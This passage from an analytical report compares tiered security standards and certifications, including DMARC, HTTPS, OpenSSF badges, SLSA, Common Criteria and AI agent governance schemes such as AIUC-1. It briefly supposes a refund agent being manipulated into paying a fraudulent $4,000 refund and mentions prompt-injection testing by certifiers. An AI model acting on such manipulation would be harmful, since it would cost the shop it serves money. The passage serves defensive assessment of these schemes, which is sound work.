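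Some owners know that a stronger setting exists and still hesitate. In a comment on Berezin's article, Sean Kamath, who runs mail servers for family members, worried that "quarantine" would make it even harder to get mail accepted by Google and Microsoft, and said he had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that free software could handle the reports after an evening of setup. But hobbyists and many small businesses may have more important things to do with that time.

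Domain owners did what the mailbox providers required. Requiring enforcement immediately would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail, so `p=none` was a sensible place to start. But a rule that accepted it for a year and then required quarantine would have given domain owners a reason to read their DMARC reports.

### HTTPS: a minimum that rose for everyone

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Report URI's crawl found 62,043 sites that used HTTPS by default in 2015 and 658,038 in June 2026, or 80.3% of the sites that responded that month. HTTP Archive, which uses a different sample of sites, reports that 97.3% of home pages on mobile loaded over HTTPS.

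Until about 2015, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, install it and remember to renew it. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. Hosting companies built the process into their services, so many owners had to click a button at most. By HTTP Archive's count, 52.6% of sites now use a Let's Encrypt certificate.

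Browser makers pushed sites to adopt HTTPS by warning visitors about unencrypted pages. In 2017, Chrome began to label these pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Chrome, Firefox and Safari now try HTTPS first and often show a warning if they have to fall back. A shop without HTTPS risked losing customers at the checkout, and it could remove the warning only by encrypting the connection. By contrast, a shop could meet Google's and Yahoo's email rules without protecting anyone from forged mail.

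HTTPS is also easier for another company to switch on a site owner's behalf. A hosting company can encrypt the shop's pages without knowing what they contain, but to write a strict CSP it has to know which scripts the shop needs. Newer protections can spread this way too. About 44% of the sites in Report URI's crawl now agree on keys using a method designed to withstand quantum computers, because Cloudflare and Google enabled it by default. Many of the owners probably don't know they have it.

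Few site owners have gone further. HTTP Strict Transport Security, a policy that makes browsers require encryption, is in use on 252,846 sites. Only 21% of them use all three settings required for browsers' built-in list of sites that get this protection even on a first visit. Site owners can also follow a free naming rule that makes the browser enforce stricter limits on a cookie, but only 802 of the 314,878 sites that set cookies use the strictest version.

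Certificates come in tiers. The cheapest kind proves control of a domain. For an Extended Validation certificate, the issuer also checks the company's legal identity. The number of sites using Extended Validation certificates fell by 51% to 4,186. Report URI blames the manual work of buying and renewing them, but that can't be the whole reason. The major browsers stopped giving these certificates a special display in the address bar in 2019, and after that few customers could tell that a shop had paid for one.

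HTTPS is therefore weak evidence that adopters move on to stronger protection. Site owners adopted encryption because browser makers and hosting companies changed what every site was expected to have, and the minimum then improved without the owners' involvement. Most owners didn't add stronger protection when the choice was left to them.

### Badges and missing levels in open-source software

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) runs a badge programme in which software projects answer a checklist about their own practices. According to BSSw, a site for developers of scientific software, the "passing" badge has 67 criteria, silver has 55 and gold has 23. Some criteria become stricter at higher levels. For example, a "bus factor" of two or more, meaning the project could continue if any one person left, is a SHOULD at silver and a MUST at gold.

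OpenSSF's *11869 Projects*, the badge programme's public list as of early September 2026, shows each project's progress but doesn't total the projects at each badge level. The number in its title includes projects that have barely started the form. The first 20 entries are a small but useful sample, because most have had about ten years to move up. Nine are still below passing. Of the other 11, four have gold (the Linux kernel, curl, Zephyr and the badge programme's own website), seven have remained at passing, and none has stopped at silver. Node.js and OpenSSL both passed in February 2016. Since then, Node.js has completed 64% of the work for silver and OpenSSL 5%.

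Four golds out of 11 is probably a far higher share than in the whole list, since early volunteers tend to be keen and the sample includes some of the world's best-known projects. The OpenJS Foundation's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Guide* calls gold "not practically achievable for most open source projects". A project with one maintainer can't meet the bus-factor rule without finding another person.

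A newer series of badges, the baseline, contains only MUST requirements, arranged in three levels. *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* (Wheeler, 2026) explains that the first level requires anyone who changes sensitive parts of a project to log in with more than a password. GitHub has required this since March 2023, so the badge site fills in the answer for every project hosted there, and the maintainers get the protection and the credit without doing anything. New requirements first appear as "future" criteria, which gives maintainers time to prepare before the minimum rises. Swift gives banks a similar warning when an advisory control is about to become mandatory.

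Adopters also need a higher level to move up to, and version 1.0 of Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a standard for proving how software was built, removed the top one. The draft version had four levels, each with requirements for the source code, the build system, the record of the build, and general security. A project that improved its build system got no credit until it had improved everything else as well. Version 1.0 set aside the source-code requirements and kept three levels for the build alone.

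According to SLSA's *Future directions*, the old Level 4 required, among other things, that a build use no undeclared components and that others be able to reproduce it. Lock (2022), in *1.0 proposal and next steps*, suggested leaving Level 4 out so that version 1.0 could signal that the standard was ready for adoption. SLSA's published explanation was that the deferred parts might still change in ways that would break earlier work, and that "a small but stable base" was more valuable. That was a reasonable choice, because changing a level penalizes projects that have already reached it. But version 1.2 still includes Build Level 4 only among its "early thoughts" about the future, so projects at Level 3 that want to go further have no higher level to reach.

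Another gap in the draft was that it explained how to produce a build record but not how to verify one. Most of the threats SLSA addresses remain until somebody compares the record with what they expected. Labels in the ACS-Provenance profile have the same limitation for agents. If no Guardian rule uses them, the $4,000 refund goes through even though it is accurately labeled.

SLSA's rules for designing levels suggest a test for other standards. Each step should take "a non-trivial but manageable amount of work", and a step that depends on several groups of people should be split if the intermediate level still has some security value. By that test, the old ASVS required too much work to reach its first level and too little to move up to its last. The last step in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) may be too large, since its Advanced level requires special hardware as well as software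 changes.

### The first figures for agents

In June 2026, Microsoft's public list of AGT implementations included four from outside the company. Dayos and Provedit claimed the Standard level, Nobulex and chamber claimed Baseline, and none claimed Advanced. Two out of four above the minimum is a higher proportion than for most web protections, but four early volunteers can't establish a pattern. The list also doesn't show whether Dayos and Provedit began at Baseline, so we can't tell whether the lower level led them to Standard.

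Claiming Advanced requires much more evidence than claiming Baseline or Standard. For the lower two levels, an adopter needs a passing test run, a named contact, agreement to the rules for reporting vulnerabilities, and at least one deployment, which may be only an evaluation. For Advanced, it also needs measurements from secure hardware, a sample of its audit log, and proof that its signing key never left the hardware. A vendor that could reach Standard by writing code may have to change where its product runs to reach Advanced.

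Microsoft's own five versions also differ in level, with Python at Advanced, TypeScript and .NET at Standard, and Rust and Go at Baseline. Standard covers six specifications, but the list shows TypeScript tests for only three of them and .NET tests for only two. Unless those entries are abbreviated, Microsoft has given its own products a level without showing all the tests for it. A count of adopters at each level would then overstate how much protection they have.

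The figures for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) concern only authorization, which controls who may use a server. The 2025 versions of the specification made it optional, which makes sense for a server that runs on the same computer as the agent. But suppose the shop's refund tool is behind an MCP server that anyone on the internet can reach. If that server has no authorization, a thief can call the tool directly without persuading the agent of anything, and the Guardian never receives the request.

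In July 2025, the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet and manually checked 119 of them. All 119 listed their tools without authenticating the caller. The true share is probably lower, because scanners can more easily identify servers that respond without authentication. Some servers are also meant to be public, and a server that lists its tools to anyone may still restrict their use. Later that year, Astrix Security examined the code of about 5,200 open-source servers and found that only 8.5% used OAuth, the basis of MCP's own authorization rules. Neither study followed servers over time, so they show what protection developers started with. MCP was introduced in late 2024 and may have changed a good deal since these studies.

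### Why some adopters moved up

How low a standard sets its minimum seems to explain little about whether adopters move on to stronger protection. DMARC and HTTPS were both optional, and both became normal after large companies put pressure on everyone else. Browser makers showed a warning until a site encrypted its connections, while mailbox providers accepted a DMARC record even if its policy was to take no action on mail that failed the check. In each case, most owners did only what was needed to remove the penalty.

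Adoption of stronger protection also depends on how much local knowledge it requires. Cloudflare can turn on a new key exchange for hundreds of thousands of sites, and GitHub can require stronger logins from all its developers, because neither has to understand what each site or project does. A strict CSP requires the owner to know every script on the site, and DMARC enforcement requires a list of everyone who sends mail in the owner's name. Mistakes in either visibly break something, while the benefit is an attack that doesn't happen. Large organizations are better able to do the work and have more to lose, which may be why DMARC enforcement is most common among the most popular domains.

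These comparisons can't prove what caused the difference, because nobody assigned websites to a high or low minimum at random and HTTPS had several advantages at once. They still support a prediction about ACS, because its optional protections fall on both sides of this divide. The makers of agent frameworks could switch on the request hash, public-key signatures and trace output for everyone, with some extra work to manage keys, since none of these requires knowing the customer's business. If they do, these protections could spread as HTTPS did. If each vendor has to choose them, the record of cookies and strict transport settings suggests that few will.

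Provenance and inventories are harder because a framework can attach labels and list components automatically, but only the shop can decide that approvals must come from its order system, or which models may handle refunds. As with CSP, many products will probably support these protections, but few rules will use them. Adding them to the core would put the labels in every message, but the shop would still have to write its own rules.

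A shop could write those rules the way a careful domain owner adopts DMARC. For a month, the Guardian would only record which refunds it would have denied. The shop would then correct any rules that would have blocked genuine customers and start enforcing the rules. Experience with `p=none` suggests that the shop should set the enforcement date before the month begins and name the person who will read the records.

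## Who checks the claim

A shop can't look up whether its refund agent reports every payment to the Guardian, the way anyone can look up a domain's DMARC record. It has to trust somebody who has examined the product, such as the vendor, a test suite's developers, a reviewer or a paid auditor. Most of them examine the product in one setup at one time, but the shop's money depends on what is running today.

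### Taking the vendor's word

A website's claim that a product is "ACS-conformant" rests only on the vendor's word, and so does the list of profiles that a host sends in an ACS handshake. But a Guardian can test part of that list while the session runs. It can verify every signature if the host declares Crypto and signs its requests, and it can recompute the hash of each refund request if the host declares Audit. It can't tell whether a provenance label is accurate, whether the inventory is complete, or whether the agent also issues store credit through a tool without a hook. These checks are small, but they apply to the session that is handling refunds, which few auditors can check.

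Self-assessments can look more rigorous than they are. Microsoft assessed its own Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) against a Cloud Security Alliance framework and reports that it meets all 25 requirements. That may well be true, but Microsoft was scoring its own product. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim et al., 2025) argues that internal auditing is insufficient and that current approaches to AI audit standards can be harmful. A perfect score could do harm if it leads a buyer to stop asking questions.

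### Tests that anyone can run

To claim an AGT level, a vendor runs Microsoft's public test suite. The suite has nine files, one for each specification, and each test's name includes the section it covers, so a failure shows which rule was broken. The vendor then opens a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code) that adds its product to the list of adopters with a link to the results. A vendor with a proprietary product may show the results only to Microsoft's maintainers under a confidentiality agreement, in which case buyers can't inspect them.

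A public test suite costs little to run, and anyone who has the software can repeat it, but it can't establish compliance with AGT's most important Baseline rule, which forbids any path around the check. A test can confirm that the interceptor catches a refund request sent to it. But if a developer connected a store-credit tool directly to the payment service and the test's author didn't know the tool existed, the test would miss it.

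It can also be unclear whose code has passed. The published commands install Microsoft's own packages and run the tests that come with them. A vendor that builds on those packages could pass even if its product calls them for only some refunds. A vendor with its own implementation has to connect the tests to it, and a mistake in that connection could hide a mistake in the product. Something similar happened with bar-capsule's ACS adapters, which used the wrong message format without their tests detecting it.

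The extra evidence for AGT's Advanced level is harder to fake because secure hardware signs a measurement of the software that was running, but that measurement may come from a staging server, a rehearsal copy of the real system. A shop could solve much of this problem by asking for the same measurement from the server that handles its refunds and comparing the two. The vendor also chooses which part of its audit log to submit, as long as the sample includes a decision that was deferred or sent for further approval.

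### Review by the standard's authors

A human reviewer can ask why the store-credit tool is missing from the diagram. Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) relies on this kind of review. According to AARM's *Conformance Requirements*, a vendor completes a testing protocol, compiles evidence for each requirement, talks to the working group, and submits the package. A conformance report follows within 14 days. The system must already be doing real work in production.

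The production rule makes the evidence more realistic, but it also means a shop's customers use the agent before anyone outside the vendor has reviewed it. The reviewers also depend on a package the vendor put together. A young standard needs adopters, so its authors have a reason to be welcoming. The small number of conformant products in AARM's registry could mean that the review is strict or that few builders have applied.

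### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt at independent certification for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, publishes the standard. At launch, AIUC's Rune Kvist compared it to SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls. Fortune (2025) also reported Kvist's forecast that the market for agent insurance would reach $500 billion by 2030. AIUC has since raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

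AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reprints the whole standard. AIUC sent it in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard has 51 current requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. These requirements include nearly 120 activities that a vendor "should" carry out and about 65 that it "may". These words don't have the meanings that Bradner gave them. AIUC's online registry determines which items are mandatory, and the scoping process determines which apply to a particular agent. Some whole requirements are optional, including monitoring across risk categories and giving users a way to intervene while the agent is working.

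For a refund agent, the "should" items include restricting the agent to approved tools, validating the details of a call before it runs, logging tool calls, and enforcing rate limits and transaction caps. The "may" items include tamper-evident logs, hooks that check a call against policy before it runs, a cryptographic identity for each agent, signed messages between agents, and human approval of sensitive actions.

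ACS is almost the reverse. Its core requires the hook, a hash chain and a basic signature but sets no limit on payments. Under AIUC-1, a $100 cap could stop the $4,000 refund even if the model treated everything the customer wrote as true. But if fifty smaller frauds got through, the vendor might be able to edit the log before the shop saw it. Under the ACS core, the shop would have a better record of the order of events, but the agent might have no cap. The two standards complement each other, so a buyer who chose only one would miss protections that the other provides.

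The certificate covers an identified system, not everything the vendor sells. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about opening hours, then sell the shop one that pays refunds. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), an auditor's guide, says that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. The shop should check that the certificate covers the tools, model version and data flows in the product it is buying.

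### Who tests, who audits and who gets paid

Schellman describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps in the vendor's controls and helps fix them. AIUC then runs simulated attacks on the system, including prompt injection and attempts to trigger unsafe tool calls. An outside firm audits the evidence, and AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

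The outside firms have established reputations. Schellman was the first auditor, BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an "Operational Controls Audit", and Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. But AIUC decides which firms may audit. By contrast, Sensiba's accreditation for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, came from ANAB, an accreditation body that didn't write that standard. The vendor also picks and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

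Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, but AIUC helps a vendor prepare and then tests the result. The international rules for bodies that certify management systems forbid doing both, because a consultant who later finds a serious fault has to admit that their own advice was poor.

Zeltser considers the chain of incentives the most important weakness. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

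AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives the company the opposite incentive, because it would bear the losses on certified agents. This is a good argument, since an insurer that expects to pay for fraudulent refunds wants to find the missing hook. But its strength depends on how AIUC and its insurance partners split each loss, and on how many certified vendors buy a policy. If a certified but uninsured agent pays out $4,000, AIUC loses some reputation but no money. Until AIUC publishes those figures, outsiders can't tell whether it gains more from issuing certificates or from refusing them.

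To its credit, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that heavy reliance on a few assurance providers could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The company is less careful in its publicity. When the audit software firm Fieldguide earned a certificate in May, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that auditors "can now confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy" (CPA Practice Advisor, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). Two months later, AIUC told the Board that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety, and buyers should rely on that later statement.

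Fieldguide holds an AIUC-1 certificate and also supplies software that auditors can use to certify other companies. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the coding tool Cursor had added AIUC-1 to its list of certifications by late August. In November, the accounting software company BlackLine said it was the first certified agent platform for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies add the certificate to their entries in its public registry.

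AIUC also gained a well-known partner in October, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined it in offering a new certification. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The partnership partly answers Zeltser's objection that AIUC-1 rested on AIUC's own authority, but it doesn't change who writes AIUC-1 or who sells the insurance.

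### From the tested build to the running agent

Agents change more often than most certified products. A vendor can replace the model, rewrite its instructions or connect a new tool in an afternoon. AIUC recommends that a bank reassess an agent after any such change, and after changes to credentials, approval thresholds, memory or monitoring. The agent schemes differ considerably in how closely their evidence matches the running product.

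| Scheme | What was running when the evidence was produced | When someone checks again |
|---|---|---|
| ACS handshake | The live session | Every session |
| AGT Baseline and Standard | A test run, plus a deployment that may be only an evaluation | No date set, and claims stay valid for the old version after a new one appears |
| AGT Advanced | A production or staging run on secure hardware | The same |
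| AARM | A production system with real work | No date set |
| AIUC-1 | The certified system | Tests at least every three months and an audit every year |

Under AIUC-1, a certificate lasts 12 months and lapses without the quarterly tests, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a customer-service agent. Suppose a change to the refund agent creates a flaw at a random moment, tests take place every T days, and each test has a probability p of finding the flaw. On average the next test is T/2 days away, and each test that misses the flaw adds another T days. The average delay before someone finds it is

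T/2 + T(1 − p)/p = T(1/p − 1/2)

If tests run every 91 days and always find the flaw, it goes undetected for about 46 days on average. If each test has only an even chance of finding it, the average rises to about 137 days. With yearly tests, the figures are about 183 and 548 days. Quarterly testing is therefore an advantage, but a dishonest customer could still have weeks to use the flaw. The calculation also assumes that each test is a fresh attempt. A tester that repeats the same attacks every quarter may miss the same flaw indefinitely.

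AIUC's submission uses an unauthorized refund as its example. The vendor supplies its tool settings, transaction limits and records of tool calls, and an independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. AIUC suggests that the report list the findings, repairs, remaining risks and conditions of approval, and leave the bank to decide whether to use the agent. A shop can't make that decision from a badge, and Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Even good testing is of little use to a buyer if the results are "reported selectively or obscurely" (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Audit Cards*).

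### Seals that attracted the wrong sites

AIUC-1 is too new to have a track record, but older web certifications have one. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically, for example by signing up with a new email address and counting the spam that arrived. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), he reported that 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

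A site that visitors have reason to distrust gains more from a seal, so it is more likely to buy one. TRUSTe's certified sites could therefore be less trustworthy than others even if the seal made no site worse. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 vendors of refund agents are careless, and that 60 of them apply for a certificate, along with 180 of the 900 careful vendors. If the certifier passes every applicant, 25% of certified vendors are careless, compared with about 5% of the rest.

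If the certifier rejects nine in ten careless applicants, about 3% of certified vendors and 12% of uncertified ones are careless, and the certificate is useful. If it rejects two-thirds, the certificate makes no difference, since 10% of each group is careless. If it rejects only half, a certificate should still make a buyer more suspicious. The result depends as much on who applies as on the quality of the audit, and a count of certificates shows neither. The certifier also has to carry out its repeat checks. The Federal Trade Commission's later case against TRUSTe concerned annual rechecks that the company had promised and often skipped.

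The technical tests behind security seals can miss serious flaws. In *Clubbing Seals* (2014), Tom Van Goethem and three colleagues studied ten seal providers. They built a web shop with known flaws and bought seals for it, and even the best provider's scanner found fewer than half the flaws. They also attacked nine certified sites with the owners' permission and found serious vulnerabilities in seven, spending no more than a day on each site.

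Some seals even helped attackers. A provider would remove its seal from a site that failed a scan, so an attacker could find newly vulnerable sites without probing them, by watching for seals that disappeared. A public registry of agent certificates could reveal weaknesses in the same way if it showed a suspension as soon as an agent failed a quarterly test. Warning buyers is probably worth that risk, but the vendor should take the affected tool offline before the notice appears.

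### Approved scanners and perfect compliance

The closest parallel to AIUC-1's quarterly tests is in the payment card industry, whose security standard, PCI DSS, requires many online merchants to have a quarterly scan from an approved company. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested the scanners on BuggyCart, an online shop they built with 35 vulnerabilities they could switch on and off.

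None of the six scanners tested fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and merchants could get certificates while major vulnerabilities remained. A separate scan of 1,203 real shopping sites, using a lightweight tool built for the study, found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified the site. Most of these sites didn't comply even though the scanners had official approval, a detailed rulebook and a fixed schedule. Following BuggyCart's example, AIUC or a regulator could cheaply keep auditors honest by building a refund agent with planted faults, such as a store-credit tool that bypasses the hook, and checking which auditors find them.

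Better auditing wouldn't fix a gap in the standard itself. In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Rock Stevens and colleagues examined US standards for tax data, payment cards and the electric grid, and found 148 security issues that would remain even with perfect compliance. Experts from organizations that used the standards assessed 49 of the issues. They confirmed 36 in their own environments and judged that another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere.

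The study concerns standards read literally as checklists, so an organization that does more than the text requires may not have these issues. But a conformance certificate shows only that the vendor did what the text required. Under AIUC-1, an auditor could find every mandatory control in good order while the vendor could still rewrite the refund log.

### Why the US gave up levels in Common Criteria

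Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has dealt with this problem of levels since the 1990s. It has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Traditionally, the vendor wrote a document listing its product's protections and the threats the product was meant to resist, and a licensed laboratory checked the product against that document. The level described how thoroughly the laboratory had checked, not how strong the protections were.

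Windows 2000 earned EAL4 in 2002, which was about as high as general commercial software went. The requirements behind that evaluation assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community". The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that this assumption ruled out nearly every computer on the internet. A refund agent could similarly earn a high level through a careful evaluation that assumed honest customers.

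From 2009, the US scheme, which the National Security Agency runs, moved from levels to protection profiles. A protection profile is a shared list of requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone. When vendors wrote their own lists, two EAL4 firewalls might have few protections in common. Evaluations were also slow, required a lot of paperwork, and could give different results at different laboratories. The new profiles came with specific tests that any laboratory could repeat.

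The scheme also requires "exact conformance". A product must meet every mandatory requirement in the profile, and the vendor can't add requirements from outside it to the evaluation. A profile may still contain options, but each has a label that explains its status:

- A vendor can include or leave out a strictly optional requirement.
- An objective requirement isn't mandatory yet, usually because few products can meet it, but the authors expect to make it mandatory later.
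- A selection-based requirement becomes mandatory if the vendor makes a particular choice elsewhere in the profile.
- An implementation-dependent requirement becomes mandatory if the product has a particular feature.

Agent standards could easily borrow these labels. Checks on saved memories would be implementation-dependent, applying to any agent with lasting memory. Rules for storing private keys would be selection-based, applying to any vendor that chose public-key signatures. Hardware evidence would be an objective requirement, so vendors would know it was coming. Most of the agent standards label all three "optional", so a buyer can't tell whether a missing protection is irrelevant to the product, not yet expected, or just left out.

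Under exact conformance, a vendor with a better protection than the profile describes gets no credit for it, and a new type of product has to wait until somebody writes a profile. Agents change quickly enough for that to be a serious problem. A certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. A customer who installs an urgent security update may no longer be running the certified version, though the scheme has a procedure for reviewing changes.

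Some evidence links thorough evaluation to better security. The sec-certs project, led by researchers at Masaryk University, matched Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. Adam Janovsky and colleagues reported in 2024 that products that met certain requirements had fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is a correlation, however. The highest evaluation levels go mostly to smart cards and similar chips, which are simpler than an operating system and which fewer people can easily examine.

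High certification levels haven't prevented serious failures either. In 2017, a team that included some of the same researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's chips generated RSA keys that let an attacker work out the private key from the public one at a practical cost. The chips had certificates at EAL5 or higher, and Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. A laboratory can examine a product thoroughly and still miss a serious fault, so the shop needs a cap on refunds even if its agent is certified at a high level.

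### Evidence that a modest certificate can help

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has shown better results than Common Criteria, even though it requires much less. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, a company completes a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, a tester also examines the company's devices. Both certificates last a year.

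In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University assessed how well the five controls would protect small businesses against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. They concluded that the controls would mitigate nearly all of them, fully or in part. That supports the choice of controls, but the researchers assumed that companies had implemented them, which a questionnaire may fail to establish.

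The British government also reports that organizations with the controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The comparison can't separate the effect of the certificate from differences in the kind of company that seeks one. A firm that gets certified may already install updates promptly, which would be the opposite of the selection that Edelman found. Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain a difference that large by itself.

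St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required all of the roughly 2,800 firms in its network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. Self-selection by careful firms can't explain the fall, because certification was mandatory. But there was no control group, and other things may have changed over the same period.

Nobody has published comparable figures for agents. AIUC could produce them, because it certifies and insures agents. It could compare insurance claims involving certified and uncertified agents with similar powers, such as issuing refunds of up to $100. If it insures only certified agents, it could compare those that adopted the optional controls with those that didn't, which would also show whether the controls are worth buying.

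## What a buyer can infer from a tiered mark

Until someone publishes such figures, a shop choosing between two refund agents has to rely largely on what the vendors say about them. Suppose one vendor advertises its agent as "ACS-conformant, with Crypto and Audit" and the other advertises only "ACS-conformant". The second agent might have both profiles too, since vendors don't have to list them. But a vendor that had added signatures would probably mention it, so the omission is evidence that the agent lacks them. Since about 1980, economists have studied how strong such evidence is.

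### Why silence counts against a seller

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about them, and shows that buyers will expect anything withheld to be unfavourable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes much the same argument.

Suppose the quality of refund agents is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If every vendor stays silent, buyers pay 50, so every vendor above 50 can charge more by proving its quality. The vendors still silent then average 25, so those between 25 and 50 prove their quality too. This continues until only the vendor with the worst product is left, and it has nothing to gain from proving its quality. Economists call this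 unravelling.

It depends on disclosure being cheap and truthful, and on buyers treating silence as bad news. If disclosure costs 10, because the vendor has to pay an auditor for example, some vendors will stay silent. Call the quality at which a vendor doesn't mind either way t. Disclosing earns it t − 10. Staying silent earns it the average quality of the silent vendors, which is t/2:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20

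Vendors below 20 stay silent, and buyers correctly pay 10 for their products. Their silence is still informative, because it lowers a buyer's estimate from 50 to 10.

Now suppose half the buyers are trusting and assume that a silent vendor's product is average. They pay 50, the sceptical half pays t/2, and a silent vendor earns the average of the two:

t − 10 = 0.25t + 25, so t ≈ 47

Nearly half of all vendors now stay silent. Trusting buyers pay more than twice what these vendors' products are worth, which is about 23 on average. If a share n of buyers are trusting and disclosure costs c, the threshold below which vendors stay silent is (2c + 100n)/(1 + n). Even one trusting buyer in ten raises it from 20 to 27. If half of buyers are trusting, free disclosure lowers the threshold only from 47 to 33, so most of the silent vendors would still not disclose if audits were cheaper.

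Vendors may also be silent because they don't know their own quality. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this lets some vendors who know their quality is low stay silent too. In the example with free disclosure and only sceptical buyers, suppose a fifth of vendors don't know how good their product is. Buyers can't tell them from vendors with something to hide, so vendors who know their quality is below about 31 can profitably stay silent. This could easily happen with agents, because a vendor that built its product on someone else's framework may not know whether the framework adds the request hash, which ACS only recommends in its core.

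Firms don't always withhold information when disclosure is costly, though. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) models costly disclosure when the information gets through imperfectly. It finds that firms disclose everything when uncertainty is very high or very low, and withhold more when it is moderate.

### How people read silence in practice

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a game in which a sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, while senders earn more for higher guesses. If unravelling worked perfectly, senders would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

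Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown. Senders' expectations of the receivers' guesses were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations. They took advantage of trusting receivers, as the vendors between 20 and 47 do in the example.

The receivers kept making this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback. A small shop may buy one refund agent in several years, and it might not learn that the log doesn't cover the amounts until a refund goes missing. The vendor talks to customers every week and soon learns which questions they ask. A laboratory game is far simpler than buying software, but learning from feedback is probably harder for a buyer in the real market. A VoxEU column on the research concludes that policymakers should help customers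 "to understand the sound of silence".

### What to make of a bare "conformant"

Suppose 30% of ACS products have the Crypto profile, and vendors mention it on the badge for 90% of those products. Of every 100 products, 27 have the profile and a badge that mentions it, 3 have the profile but no mention of it, and 70 lack it. If a badge doesn't mention Crypto, the chance that the product has it is 3 in 73, or about 4%. If vendors mention it for only 40% of the products that have it, the chance is 18 in 88, or about 20%. In both cases, the shop should assume the profile is missing until the vendor says otherwise, and it can ask the vendor in one email.

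How much a buyer can infer from a profile's omission depends on the rest of the brochure. A vendor that names Crypto and Audit but not Provenance evidently knows what the profiles are and thinks customers care about them, so Provenance is almost certainly absent. The omission is weaker evidence when the brochure names no profiles, because the vendor's marketing staff may not know about them.

Naming a profile also costs much less than proving a level. A vendor that has built the Crypto profile can claim it by adding one word to its website. The Advanced level of Microsoft's toolkit requires hardware evidence, and a vendor could reasonably decide its customers won't pay for that evidence. The absence of "Advanced" is therefore weaker evidence that a protection is missing than the absence of "Crypto" is.

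A missing profile isn't always a defect, since a coding tool may have no use for signatures that settle disputes between companies. A shop buying an agent that pays refunds needs to know which profiles matter for that task before it can count an unmentioned one against the agent.

### When more levels help

An ordered scale would spare the shop some of that work, but adding levels may not give buyers more information, because it also changes what vendors do. *A Theory of Multitier Ecolabel Competition* (Fischer and Lyon, 2019) studies environmental labels, which resemble security labels in that buyers can't check the quality themselves. A labeling body with no rival prefers a single pass mark when many producers can improve quality cheaply and their costs are similar, and several tiers when many producers have high costs and the costs vary widely.

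In a hypothetical example, buyers pay $50,000 extra for a product with a strict label, which gives 100 points of protection, and $20,000 extra for one with a modest label, which gives 40.

| | Cost of the strict label | Cost of the modest label | Choice if only strict exists | Choice if both exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost vendor | $40,000 | $5,000 | Strict, for a $10,000 profit | Modest, for a $15,000 profit |
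| High-cost vendor | $80,000 | $15,000 | No label | Modest, for a $5,000 profit |

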